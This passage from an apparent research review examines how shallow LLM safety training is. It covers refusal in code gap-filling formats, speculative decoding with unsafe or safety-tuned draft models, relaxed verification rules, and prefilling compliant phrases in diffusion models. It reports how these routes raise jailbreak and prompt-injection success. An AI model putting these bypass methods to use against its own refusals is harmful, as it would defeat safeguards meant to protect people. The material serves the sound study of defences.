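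Missing safety training alone can't explain the lower refusal rate, since the same models refused much more often in the other setting. But the lower rate combines completion and translation requests, and refusals varied with the task. Zephyr-7B-beta refused none of the completion requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo refused none of the translation requests. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a gap, let alone the effect of a suffix.

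Code input does not always weaken refusal. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, describes RedCode, a benchmark that tested 19 models working as coding agents. The models were more likely to reject risky tasks presented as code than the same kind of tasks described in natural language. Agents run code as well as write it, which may partly explain the difference.

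### An experiment that would separate training from format

A better test would take one aligned model and one set of requests, and ask for each piece of code in four formats.

| Format | Assistant header? | Text after the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat request | Yes | No |
| Chat request showing both sides of the gap | Yes | Yes |
| Gap-filling format, prefix only | No | No |
| Gap-filling format, prefix and suffix | No | Yes |

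If refusal depends on the header, it should be common in the two chat formats and rare in the two gap-filling formats. If having to join the suffix prevents refusal, the model should refuse less whenever text follows the gap, with or without a header. If completion tools have high failure rates only because they use base models, an aligned model should refuse about equally often in all four formats. The prefix-only version should keep the same markers and leave the suffix empty, so that the markers don't become another difference.

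The suffix should vary too. Some suffixes could follow almost any code, some make sense only after the requested code, and some would fit a function that declines to run. A model that refuses only with the last kind can express a refusal in code, but whether it does depends on whether the suffix is compatible with a refusal.

Running the base version of the model through the same formats would show how much safety training contributed to each result. The test would also need harmless requests, because a model that can't fill gaps at all would look safe. Human reviewers would need to check at least a sample of the outputs, since a refusal might be a comment, an error or an empty output.

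The experiment could also measure the per-token KL divergence between the aligned and base models across the gap. A peak at the start of the gap, like the one at the start of a chat response, would mean that safety training had affected gap filling, although part of the peak could reflect coding style. If the divergence stayed near zero throughout, that would mean training had barely changed how the model fills gaps.

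No published study appears to have run this experiment, perhaps for a practical reason. Zhang, Cui and colleagues argue that chat models can't use the gap-filling format directly because the chat template conflicts with its markers. But when Chang and colleagues gave the same gap-filling markers to base and instruction-tuned models, many of the instruction-tuned ones still filled gaps well, so the experiment is feasible with open-weight models.

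### Chat training makes models worse at filling gaps

The choice of model for such an experiment matters because instruction tuning damages some models' gap filling far more than others'. The table shows the share of problems that models in Chang and colleagues' study solved before and after instruction tuning. In HumanEval Infilling, models fill in single missing lines of Python, while SAFIM has larger gaps and covers four programming languages.

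| Model | HumanEval Infilling, before | After | SAFIM, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.0% | 61.9% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.0% | 70.3% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 67.8% | 47.0% | 60.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 68.0% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 11.0% |

The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model would suit the experiment well. The larger DeepSeek model fails most of SAFIM's harmless problems and might fail on harmful ones for the same reason, so it would be a poor choice. Many of the errors that appear after instruction tuning come from writing unnecessary code, which accounted for 10% of the base Qwen 7B model's failures and 48% of the instruction-tuned version's in samples of 50 failures on HumanEval Infilling.

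The results are worse when researchers describe the gap to a chat model in words. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B model this way, and it solved 13.5% of SAFIM's Python problems even after they trimmed its output. The same model solved 46.4% of the full benchmark when Chang and colleagues used the gap-filling markers. The two tests cover different languages, but the difference in scores is large enough to suggest that the model keeps much of the skill after chat training and needs the original format to use it.

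Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about a million gap-filling examples, which raised its score on the Python problems to 45.5%. They didn't measure refusal, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken. An aligned model fine-tuned this way might therefore lose some of its safety, unless the developer adds a defence such as the one Tian and colleagues built for code models.

*Instruction-aware fill-in-the-middle* takes the opposite approach, starting with a base model that fills gaps well and teaching it to follow instructions. In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth section to the format, marked by its own token, for a short description of the missing code. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 123,000 examples. On a benchmark of short Python functions with instructions,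 the two models' average score rose from 87.8% to 94.7%. The official instruction-tuned versions, given the task in words, scored 39.4% and 21.8%.

Sun and colleagues ran one test that bears on refusal, although it used only harmless code. They rewrote the instructions to conflict with the surrounding program. The base DeepSeek model followed the instruction 54.4% of the time, and the retrained model 80.9%. The text around a gap therefore doesn't fully determine what a model writes there, and training can change how much an instruction influences the result. A developer might also use the instruction section to teach a model when to refuse. Without such training, a model that follows instructions more closely may also follow harmful ones more closely. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave safety training for infilling to future work.

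These studies also help explain why base models remain common in completion tools. Until developers can add chat training without losing accuracy, a safer model will often complete code less accurately. Search and replace recovers some of that accuracy, but not always all of it. On SAFIM, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 38.5% of problems when asked in words and 54.4% with search and replace, while the base model solved 70.0% by filling gaps.

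### Which tools use which kind of model?

Zhang, Cui and colleagues list GitHub Copilot, Augment and Continue.dev among the tools that use fill-in-the-middle for autocomplete. Completions have to appear almost instantly, which favours small models. Sun and colleagues cite JetBrains' Mellum, which has four billion parameters. Agents such as Claude Code and Cline instead plan changes and edit several files, so they need models that can follow instructions. Many editors combine autocomplete with a second model that edits code on request, so a programmer may be using two models with quite different safety training in the same window.

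Mistral's gap-filling interface accepts a prompt and an optional suffix. Its documentation lists no field for chat messages or a system prompt, so developers can't add safety instructions in the usual place. Without a suffix, the model continues from the prompt. Outside researchers could therefore compare completions with and without a suffix on a commercial service. The interface alone doesn't show how much safety training the model has had.

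Some newer models support both ways of working. Zhang, Cui and colleagues added search-and-replace infilling to Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder series, and the largest chat model in the series solved 73.8% of SAFIM's problems with it. The older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base model solved 70.0% by filling gaps. A tool built on the newer model could therefore keep the assistant header without losing accuracy on these problems, but it would have to run a far larger model.

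## Does speculative decoding change whether a model refuses?

A large language model normally has to run once for every token it generates. *Speculative decoding* speeds this up by having a small *draft model* propose the next few tokens and the large *target model* check them. The draft model proposes even the opening words of a response, and it may have had much weaker safety training than the target model. Whether an unsafe draft model makes the system less safe depends on how the software checks its tokens.

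### How the exact check works

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced speculative decoding in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind developed it independently and described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

In each round, the draft model generates several tokens, say five. The target model then processes all five in one pass and computes its own next-token distribution at each position. This takes about as long as generating a single token, because loading the model's weights from memory takes up most of the time.

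The software then goes through the draft's tokens from left to right. If the target gives token $x$ probability $p(x)$ and the draft gives it $q(x)$, the software keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later ones, and draws a replacement from the normalised excess of $p$ over $q$:

$$p'(x)=\frac{\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_v \max(0,\,p(v)-q(v))}$$

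If the target model accepts all five tokens, its pass also supplies a sixth, so each round produces between one and six tokens. Both groups made large models about two to three times faster.

The output follows the target's distribution exactly, and the proof is short. Token $x$ can appear in two ways. The draft can propose it and the software keep it, which has probability

$$q(x)\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)=\min(p(x),q(x)).$$

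Or the software can reject the draft's token and draw $x$ instead. The chance of a rejection is $1-\sum_v\min(p(v),q(v))$. Since $p$ sums to one, this equals $\sum_v\max(0,p(v)-q(v))$, the denominator of $p'$. The two cancel, so the redraw contributes $\max(0,p(x)-q(x))$. Adding the two cases gives

$$\min(p(x),q(x))+\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))=p(x).$$

This holds for any draft model and after any preceding text, so the whole response also follows the target's distribution.

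Suppose the first token of the response to a harmful request must be either "refuse" or "comply". The target model nearly always picks "refuse", while the draft model usually picks "comply".

| | Refuse | Comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target's probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Draft's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Proposed by the draft and kept | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Redrawn after a rejection | 0.75 | 0 |
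| Output | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The software always keeps "refuse" but keeps "comply" only one time in sixteen. All the rejected probability, 0.75, goes to "refuse", which brings the probability of refusing back to 0.95.

The unsafe draft reduces the speedup but doesn't make the output less safe, because the software throws away three-quarters of the draft's first tokens. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements consistent with this. With exact checking, two pairs of models ran 1.65 to 1.85 times faster than the target alone on programming and mathematics, but only 1.05 and 1.33 times faster on jailbreak prompts, where the drafts mostly complied and the targets mostly refused.

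Exact checking preserves the target's weaknesses too. If the target would continue a harmful opening, the combined system will continue it just as often.

### A test with a draft trained to be unsafe

Real software can have bugs that a proof doesn't rule out, so *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared target models' outputs with and without speculative decoding. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely token, so exact checking should reproduce the target model's response word for word.

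The main experiment had 16,783 paired samples from three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, the largest with three billion parameters. The 953 prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Kadadekar measured differences with Cohen's $h$, which compares two rates:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

By convention, an $h$ below 0.2 counts as trivial.

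In the most demanding test, Kadadekar trained a one-billion-parameter draft model on human preference data with the labels reversed, so it learned to prefer the harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original. But when the same three-billion-parameter target model checked each draft's tokens, the two outputs were byte-for-byte identical in all 4,006 cases. The target's refusal rate on AdvBench was 79% with either draft.

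That match is closer than the theory guarantees. The two drafts' tokens should fail the check at different points, which could have led to different rounding errors. Comparing how many tokens the software kept from each draft would help confirm that the unsafe draft was really in use.

Speculative decoding changed the wording of some outputs. In the main experiment, 90.7% of outputs with exact checking were identical to the target's own. Of the 267 that differed, 10 received a different safety label. The largest effect on AdvBench refusals was a drop from 79% to 78% ($h=0.024$), which came from changing the numerical precision of the calculations, not the draft. That change altered roughly half of the outputs but had little effect on any safety score.

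These results cover one serving system, vLLM, at temperature zero. The study used only 100 AdvBench prompts, and a single comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 7 to 8 percentage points. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter target, which refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests, but didn't run it without speculative decoding for comparison. Kadadekar set the cutoff for a negligible effect, $h=0.1$, after the results were in, but this matters little because 0.024 is also far below the conventional threshold.

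### Where the guarantee ends

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and checking several tokens together can round differently from generating them one at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore claim to preserve the target model's distribution only "within hardware numerics". They note that even at temperature zero, one changed token can lead to a very different response. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour compliance, but it could change the outcome when a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply.

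Relaxing the check to gain speed causes a bigger change. Leviathan and colleagues proposed an early version called *lenience*, which multiplies $q(x)$ by a factor $l$ below 1 before comparing it with $p(x)$. A token's probability can then be at most $1/l$ times its probability under the target. On a translation task, lowering $l$ from 1 to 0.1 raised the speed-up from 2.5 times to 5 times.

Limiting a token to ten times its proper probability is much less reassuring when the token starts a harmful answer than when it is a rare synonym in a translation, where the increase may be harmless. The table applies several relaxed rules to the earlier example, in which the target complies 5% of the time and the draft 80%. The formulas for the mixing and cutoff rules come from *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026).

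| Rule for keeping a draft token | Chance that the output complies |
| --- | --- |
| Exact check | 5% |
| Lenience, $l=0.5$ | 10% |
| Lenience, $l=0.1$ | 50% |
| Equal mixture of the target and draft | 42.5% |
| Keep any token at least 10% as likely as the target's top choice | 0% |
| Keep any token at least 5% as likely as the target's top choice | 80% |

The last two rows differ so much because a cutoff rule uses the target only to determine which tokens are allowed, and the output follows the draft among those tokens. "Comply" is just too unlikely to qualify at the 10% cutoff but qualifies at 5%, where the system complies as often as the unsafe draft does.

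*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested only answer quality, but found that easy benchmarks can hide this sort of distortion. Compared with the target model sampling alone under the same cutoff, a cutoff rule lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 6.67 points on competition problems.

Some newer systems draft a branching tree of possible continuations, or add extra prediction heads to the target model so that it needs no separate draft model. Both keep the guarantee if the check stays exact. However, Medusa, which adds extra heads, uses a relaxed check called *typical acceptance*, whose cutoff loosens when the target model is uncertain. No published study appears to have tested how tree or multi-head systems affect refusal.

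Kadadekar tested typical acceptance with ordinary draft models and found no significant effect. In each pair of models, the safety label changed for only two to four of the 953 prompts. But at temperature zero, typical acceptance in that system accepts a draft token almost only when it is the target's top token, so the draft's preferences could have little effect on the output.

### Relaxed checking weakens refusal more than other abilities

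Other relaxed rules can accept tokens that aren't the target's top choice, even at temperature zero. One accepts the target's second choice if its score is close enough to that of the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested six such rules on 200 jailbreak prompts, with settings ranging from cautious to aggressive. The draft models were a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each paired with an eight-billion-parameter target from the same family.

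They report most results as the share of the gap between draft and target that a system retains, where 0% means the system matches the draft and 100% means it matches the target. The table converts these averages into attack success rates.

| System | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target alone | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Draft alone | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Exact check | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| Relaxed check, average of six rules | 25.8% | 34.3% |
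| Relaxed check, but exact for the first token | 6.9% | 30.9% |
| Relaxed check, but exact for the first four tokens | 6.0% | 8.3% |

With relaxed checking, the attack success rate more than doubled for Qwen3 and quadrupled for Llama 3. Ordinary abilities suffered less, with the systems retaining 81% to 93% of the gap on programming and mathematics but 78% and 68% on jailbreaks. Safety also began to fall sooner, in several cases when the software was keeping only about 30% of draft tokens, while scores on ordinary tasks often held up until it was keeping about 70%. A developer who checked only those scores could easily miss the loss of safety.

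The exact check gave 15.9% for Llama 3, but at temperature zero it should have been almost the same as the target's 8.5%. The gap is about 15 prompts, and rounding, inconsistent judging or a flaw in the implementation could explain it. Smaller differences in the table are therefore hard to interpret. Relaxed checking has a larger effect, which appears in both model families.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the loss of safety with a bound on how much a relaxed rule can change the average score $M$ that an evaluator gives to responses:

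$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{relaxed}}[M]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{exact}}[M]\big|\le\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t\, I_t$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance between the output distribution under the relaxed rule and the target model's distribution at position $t$. $I_t$ is the largest change in expected score that the choice of token at that position can cause if the target model generates the rest. A large $\mathrm{TV}_t$ does little damage at positions where $I_t$ is small.

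To estimate $I_t$, they tried several of the target's most likely tokens at a position, had the target finish the response several times after each, and compared the average scores. On the safety tests, the choice of token mattered mostly at the first few positions. In programming and mathematics, it mattered more evenly across the response, since a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong.

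Like prefilling, this method intervenes on the response, so it gives more direct evidence about position than a KL curve does. It also doesn't depend on harmful text from another model. But once a response has become a refusal, changing a later word will rarely turn it into a harmful answer. Low values of $I_t$ at later positions therefore don't show what the target model would do in the middle of a harmful answer.

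The bound suggests checking the first few tokens exactly and relaxing the rule afterwards. For Qwen3, checking one token exactly was enough to undo the average damage. Llama 3 needed about four, perhaps because its output kept diverging from the target's for longer under the relaxed rules. Checking four tokens exactly had almost no effect on average speed. With larger targets, checking one token exactly raised the share of the gap retained on jailbreaks from 73% to 97% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 57% to 69% for Llama-3.3-70B.

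Checking the opening tokens exactly also helped when the bad behaviour came later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested prompt injections whose effects appeared only after the exactly checked tokens. In these attacks, material given to the model contains instructions that conflict with the user's task. Checking the first 12 tokens exactly lowered Qwen3's attack success rate from 58.5% to 39.5%, close to the target's own 37.5%. They suggest that the draft disagrees with the target more often after an opening in the target's style, so even a relaxed rule rejects more of the draft's tokens.

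Exact early checking also helps above temperature zero. On jailbreaks with the smaller Qwen3 pair, checking the first token exactly recovered 24 to 27 percentage points of the gap at every temperature tested from 0 to 1. Neither Kadadekar nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a safety test of a fully exact check above temperature zero, so the assurance for it still rests on the proof.

### Letting a safer draft change the answer

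If a relaxed check lets the draft influence the output, a draft that is safer than the target could improve the system. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, built a defence on this idea. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the kind of examples that Qi and colleagues used to teach recovery from harmful openings. This small model proposes tokens for a larger one and also shifts the probabilities from which the software chooses:

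$$F(x)=P_{\text{target}}(x)+\alpha\big(P_{\text{draft}}(x)-P_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the draft's probabilities count, from 0 (only the target's count) to 1 (only the draft's count). Suppose that partway through a harmful answer, the target gives a refusal a probability of 0.02 and the draft gives it 0.90. With $\alpha=0.3$, the combined score is about 0.28, and the answer would probably continue. With $\alpha=0.8$, it is about 0.72, and the system would probably refuse.

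Keeping $\alpha$ high all the time would make the system nearly as weak as TinyLlama at ordinary tasks, so the software switches between two modes. It starts in a utility mode, with $\alpha=0.3$ for Llama 2, and mostly considers only tokens that both models rank highly. At regular intervals, it calculates the *match ratio*, the share of recent output tokens that the draft proposed and the combined distribution accepted. A low ratio suggests that the target is likely to comply and the draft is likely to refuse. The software then switches to a safety mode, with $\alpha=0.8$, and considers tokens that either model ranks highly, because requiring both to rank a token highly might exclude a refusal token that the target ranks too low.

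Wang, Zhu and Cheng prefilled responses with 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The table gives attack success rates. SafeDecoding, which adjusts only the first few tokens, also uses a second model, but that model was not trained to recover.

| Model and defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no defence | 33.0% | 34.2% | 34.6% |
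| with SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| fine-tuned on recovery examples | 1.2% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| with the safer draft | 3.6% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, no defence | 68.2% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| with SafeDecoding | 64.6% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| fine-tuned on recovery examples | 20.6% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| with the safer draft | 10.9% | 10.3% | 14.6% |

The safer draft worked about as well as fine-tuning Llama 2 itself, and better than fine-tuning Vicuna. It lowered the rate at 40 tokens from 27.9% to 8.2% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Kadadekar calculated that the largest effect in these experiments was $h=1.30$, more than 50 times the largest effect on AdvBench refusals in the tests of ordinary speculative decoding.

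The defence had little effect on refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests. Llama-2-7B refused 20.8% of them with the defence and 20.0% without it, compared with 29.6% after fine-tuning on recovery examples. The defence had a larger effect on mathematics, lowering the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 32.3% to 26.5%. The system still took 8% to 29% less time per token than the target alone.

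The late refusals come from the draft model, so the target model is no more deeply aligned than before. Anyone who can run the target without the draft gets the original behaviour back. Even so, a draft model with about a billion parameters turned a target 12 times its size away from a harmful answer that had already begun. The two models must share a vocabulary, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested no target with more than 13 billion parameters. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) trains the small model with the same set-up but changes how that model's predictions steer the target, and tests Qwen3 models, among others.

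## What counts as early in a diffusion model?

Speculative decoding splits the work between two models but still generates text from left to right. A *diffusion language model* doesn't follow that order, so the first token it finalizes can be anywhere in the text. The claim that safety training mainly changes "the first few tokens" could therefore refer to the tokens at the beginning of the text or to those the model finalizes first.

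### How a masked response becomes text

Most of the measurements come from two open-weight masked diffusion models, LLaDA (eight billion parameters) and Dream (seven billion). LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model.

A masked diffusion model begins with the user's message followed by a row of identical mask tokens, one for each position in the response. In each round, or *denoising step*, the model reads the whole row and predicts a token for every masked position at once. The software keeps some of these predictions and discards the rest. Keeping a prediction is called *commitment*, and in a standard masked model a committed token never changes. In the next step, the model uses the new tokens as context to predict the remaining positions again, repeating until no masks are left. Because the model reads the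 text on both sides of a gap, a committed token can influence the words before it as well as those after it.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, a paper on safety training for diffusion models, give the usual training objective. For each example, training draws a masking rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability, and scores the model on the hidden tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\ln q_\theta(x^i\mid \mathbf{x}_\lambda)\right]$$

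Here $x^i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $\mathbf{x}_\lambda$ is the partly masked text. The factor $1/\lambda$ puts lightly and heavily masked examples on the same scale. In a 100-token text, a masking rate $\lambda$ of 0.1 hides about 10 tokens and gives each a weight of 10, while a rate of 0.9 hides about 90 and gives each a weight of about 1.1. The model learns to predict any token from any selection of the others.

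The software chooses which positions to commit, so the same model can write in many orders. It can go from left to right or pick positions at random. More often, it picks the positions where the model's predictions are most certain, for example those where the top token has the highest probability.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France in a full sentence, the response has six positions, and the software commits the two most confident predictions in each step. A run might go like this:

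| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ |
| After step 1 | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | France | ▢ | Paris |
| After step 2 | ▢ | capital | of | France | ▢ | Paris |
| After step 3 | The | capital | of | France | is | Paris |

The model committed "Paris", the last word of the sentence, in the first step and "The", the first word, in the last step. In a left-to-right model, the number of response tokens already present when the model chooses a token also gives that token's place in the text. Here the model chose "Paris" when no other response tokens were present, but five words precede it in the finished sentence.

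### The effect of training fades with time, whatever the order

Jeung and colleagues adapted Qi and colleagues' comparison of aligned and base models to this setting. They took 150 harmful requests from the BeaverTails safety dataset and had the base version of LLaDA answer them. They then rebuilt each answer one token at a time. If $S_{k-1}$ is the set of positions filled before step $k$, and $i_k$ is the next position to fill, the measurement at step $k$ is

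$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{S_{k-1}})_{i_k}\,\Big\|\,q_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{S_{k-1}})_{i_k}\Big).$$

When the order is left to right, $S_{k-1}$ is the first $k-1$ tokens, and the measure is the same per-token KL divergence as before. Jeung and colleagues also filled the positions in order of the base model's confidence and in random order. Under all three orders, the aligned versions LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5 differed most from the base model in the earliest steps, and the difference soon faded.

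The random order is the most informative because its early steps fill positions throughout the response. The divergence was still concentrated in those steps. If safety training had changed only the predictions for the beginning of the text, the divergence would have been spread over all the steps, because those positions are filled at random times. The divergence therefore seems to depend mainly on how much of the answer is already there, and much less on where the next token goes.

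This fits the argument that confident predictions leave little to learn. When training hides 90% of a refusal, the model has to work out from the request that the response is a refusal. The visible words make that clear when only 10% is hidden, and a base model could probably fill in the rest. Safety training should therefore mostly change the predictions a model makes when little text is visible.

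However, some of the early divergence may reflect response length. Refusals are short, and these models commonly pad the rest of the response with end-of-text tokens. Before any tokens are filled in, the aligned model might predict padding at position 100, where the base model predicts another sentence of the answer. That would count as a large divergence far from the opening, although it follows from the same prediction of a short refusal.

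### One phrase at five positions

A divergence curve doesn't show which tokens determine the outcome, so Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used prefilling. In a diffusion model, researchers can fix text anywhere in the response before generation starts. Wang and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with 128 masked positions for each response. They fixed a short phrase, either an agreement to help or a refusal, at one of five positions. The table gives the share of responses that a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labeled harmful.

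| Model and phrase | No phrase | Start | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Instruct, compliant phrase | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream-Instruct, compliant phrase | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA base, refusal phrase | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal phrase | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

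The compliant phrase was always in place before the first denoising step, so its timing was the same at all five positions. Moving it from the start to three-quarters of the way through lowered LLaDA-Instruct's rate of harmful output by 64 percentage points. The beginning of the text therefore keeps much of its importance even when a model can write in any order.

But the phrase also had an effect far from the beginning. At token 96, the compliant phrase raised LLaDA-Instruct's rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. In a left-to-right model, a phrase at that point couldn't change the 95 tokens before it, which would normally open with a refusal. A diffusion model generates those tokens with the phrase already in place. Wang and colleagues call this *shallow-step alignment*, meaning that tokens committed in the earliest steps strongly influence safety even when they aren't at the beginning of the response.

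The evidence for this is much weaker in Dream. At tokens 64 and 96, the compliant phrase raised harmful output by only about three points. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may make it depend more on the text before each position. Jeung and colleagues suspect something similar, because Dream mostly produced end-of-text tokens when they made it write from right to left.

A phrase placed later also leaves less room after it. At token 96, only a quarter of the response remains, which is not much space for detailed instructions. Some of the decline across the table could come from this lack of space rather than from any special role of the opening.

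### Refusal words that appear and then vanish

The position test varies a phrase's place in the response but not the step at which it appears. To vary the step, Wang and colleagues let generation run normally until a chosen step between 1 and 64. If "sorry" or "can't" was then the model's top prediction at any masked position, they committed it immediately. On a mixed set of 100 harmful prompts, intervening in the earliest steps reduced the base models' harmful output most. With interventions after step 8, the base models' rates of harmful output drifted back towards normal. In the aligned models, the benefit was mostly gone by steps 16 to 32.

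This overstates how quickly committed words lose their influence. If no masked position had a refusal word as its top prediction at the chosen step, the researchers left the run unchanged. Such cases probably become more common as the model fills in more of a harmful answer, so late interventions would look weak partly because they happened less often.

Wang and colleagues also examined why aligned models sometimes comply. For each model, they compiled a list of refusal words from tokens that the aligned version favoured more than the base version did in the early steps. They then checked whether any word on the list became the top prediction at one of the first 16 positions, and whether the model committed it.

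| Model and outcome | Refusal word became top prediction | Model committed it | Average persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Instruct, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA-Instruct, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream-Instruct, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream-Instruct, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps, before commitment, in which the refusal words' combined probability stayed above a threshold.

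The table points to a failure that left-to-right models don't have. A left-to-right model has to choose a token at each position before moving on. In a diffusion model, a refusal word can be the top prediction at one position for several steps while the software commits tokens elsewhere. If those tokens begin a harmful answer, the refusal word no longer fits, so it stops being the top prediction and never enters the text. Wang and colleagues used this finding to build a decoding method that commits persistent refusal words early.

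The gap in commitment rates is less surprising than it looks, because a response that commits refusal words is usually a refusal. Refusal words appeared in nearly all the unsafe runs, which is more interesting, but this may exaggerate how close the models came to refusing. LLaDA's list includes "sorry" and "cannot" but also "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily appear in a helpful answer. The researchers removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but they checked this using programming exercises, where a word like "information" would rarely come up. The persistence threshold was also low, at about 0.6% of the probability for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.

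The unsafe runs may not be typical either. The aligned models gave harmful output on only 1% to 2% of plain requests, so most of the unsafe runs probably came from the study's harder tests.

### Why another study found that the middle matters more

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, had reported nearly the opposite. They also fixed phrases at different positions in LLaDA-Instruct's responses, and harmful output became more common as the phrase moved later. With a phrase at the start, the responses were short, and the model often agreed to help but quickly went back to refusing. With a phrase in the middle, it sometimes opened with a refusal and then abandoned it. They conclude that safety depends more on the middle tokens than the initial ones, and propose training refusals in the middle.

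The studies disagree about the start of a response as well as the middle. When a compliant phrase came first, the same model produced harmful output 93.9% of the time in one study but often recovered in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | StrongREJECT | 100 from AdvBench |
| Phrase | The same at every position | Agreement at the start, procedural wording later |
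| Positions | Tokens 1 to 96 of 128 | Tokens 1 to 160 |
| Counted as harmful | "Unsafe" from Llama-Guard-3-8B | 4 or 5 out of 5 from GPT-4.1 |

The wording is probably the most important difference. Most of Xie and colleagues' opening phrases only agreed to help, which leaves room for the next sentence to refuse. A few also announced that the answer would follow, as Wang and colleagues' phrase always did, which makes an immediate refusal more awkward. Xie and colleagues' later phrases went further by implying that the response was already partway through a set of instructions. The model has to write suitable text on both sides of such a phrase for it to make sense. Xie and colleagues therefore changed the position and the strength of the phrase together, and either could have caused the increase.

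Keeping the phrase constant is a better test of position, but it is imperfect because a phrase that agrees to help fits naturally at the start of a response and less well further in. Some of the decline that Wang and colleagues measured may come from this poor fit, and some of the rise that Xie and colleagues measured may come from a good fit.

The choice of judge could also have lowered Xie and colleagues' result at the start. They had GPT-4.1 score how useful a response would be for causing real harm, so a short response that agreed and then said little would score low. Llama Guard only had to label a response safe or unsafe. When Xie and colleagues checked their scoring method with a smaller version of GPT-4.1, it matched human judgements 92% of the time, but they used answers from Llama-2-7B, which doesn't write in this way.

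Response length also matters. Xie and colleagues placed phrases as far in as token 160, so their responses must have been longer than the 128 tokens in the other study. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diffusion models, reports that increasing length alone, with no text fixed in advance, raised harmful output from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. A longer response leaves more room for harmful material around a phrase in the middle.

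Wang and colleagues have the stronger evidence that the opening matters more, because they changed only the position of the phrase. Xie and colleagues show that suitable wording in the middle can overturn a refusal at the start, but not that the middle matters more. A decisive test would place both kinds of phrase at every position, with the same response length and judge. More generally, fixing text around masked gaps can defeat the refusals these models would otherwise open with.

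### In practice, LLaDA writes roughly from left to right

Xie and colleagues also measured the order in which LLaDA fills in a response when nothing is fixed in advance. They had it write 128-token responses in 32 steps, or four tokens per step, and recorded the average position of the tokens committed at each step. The average moved almost steadily from the beginning of the response to the end, and its path was nearly the same for ordinary and harmful requests. Two other models, Dream and MMaDA, showed a similar tendency.

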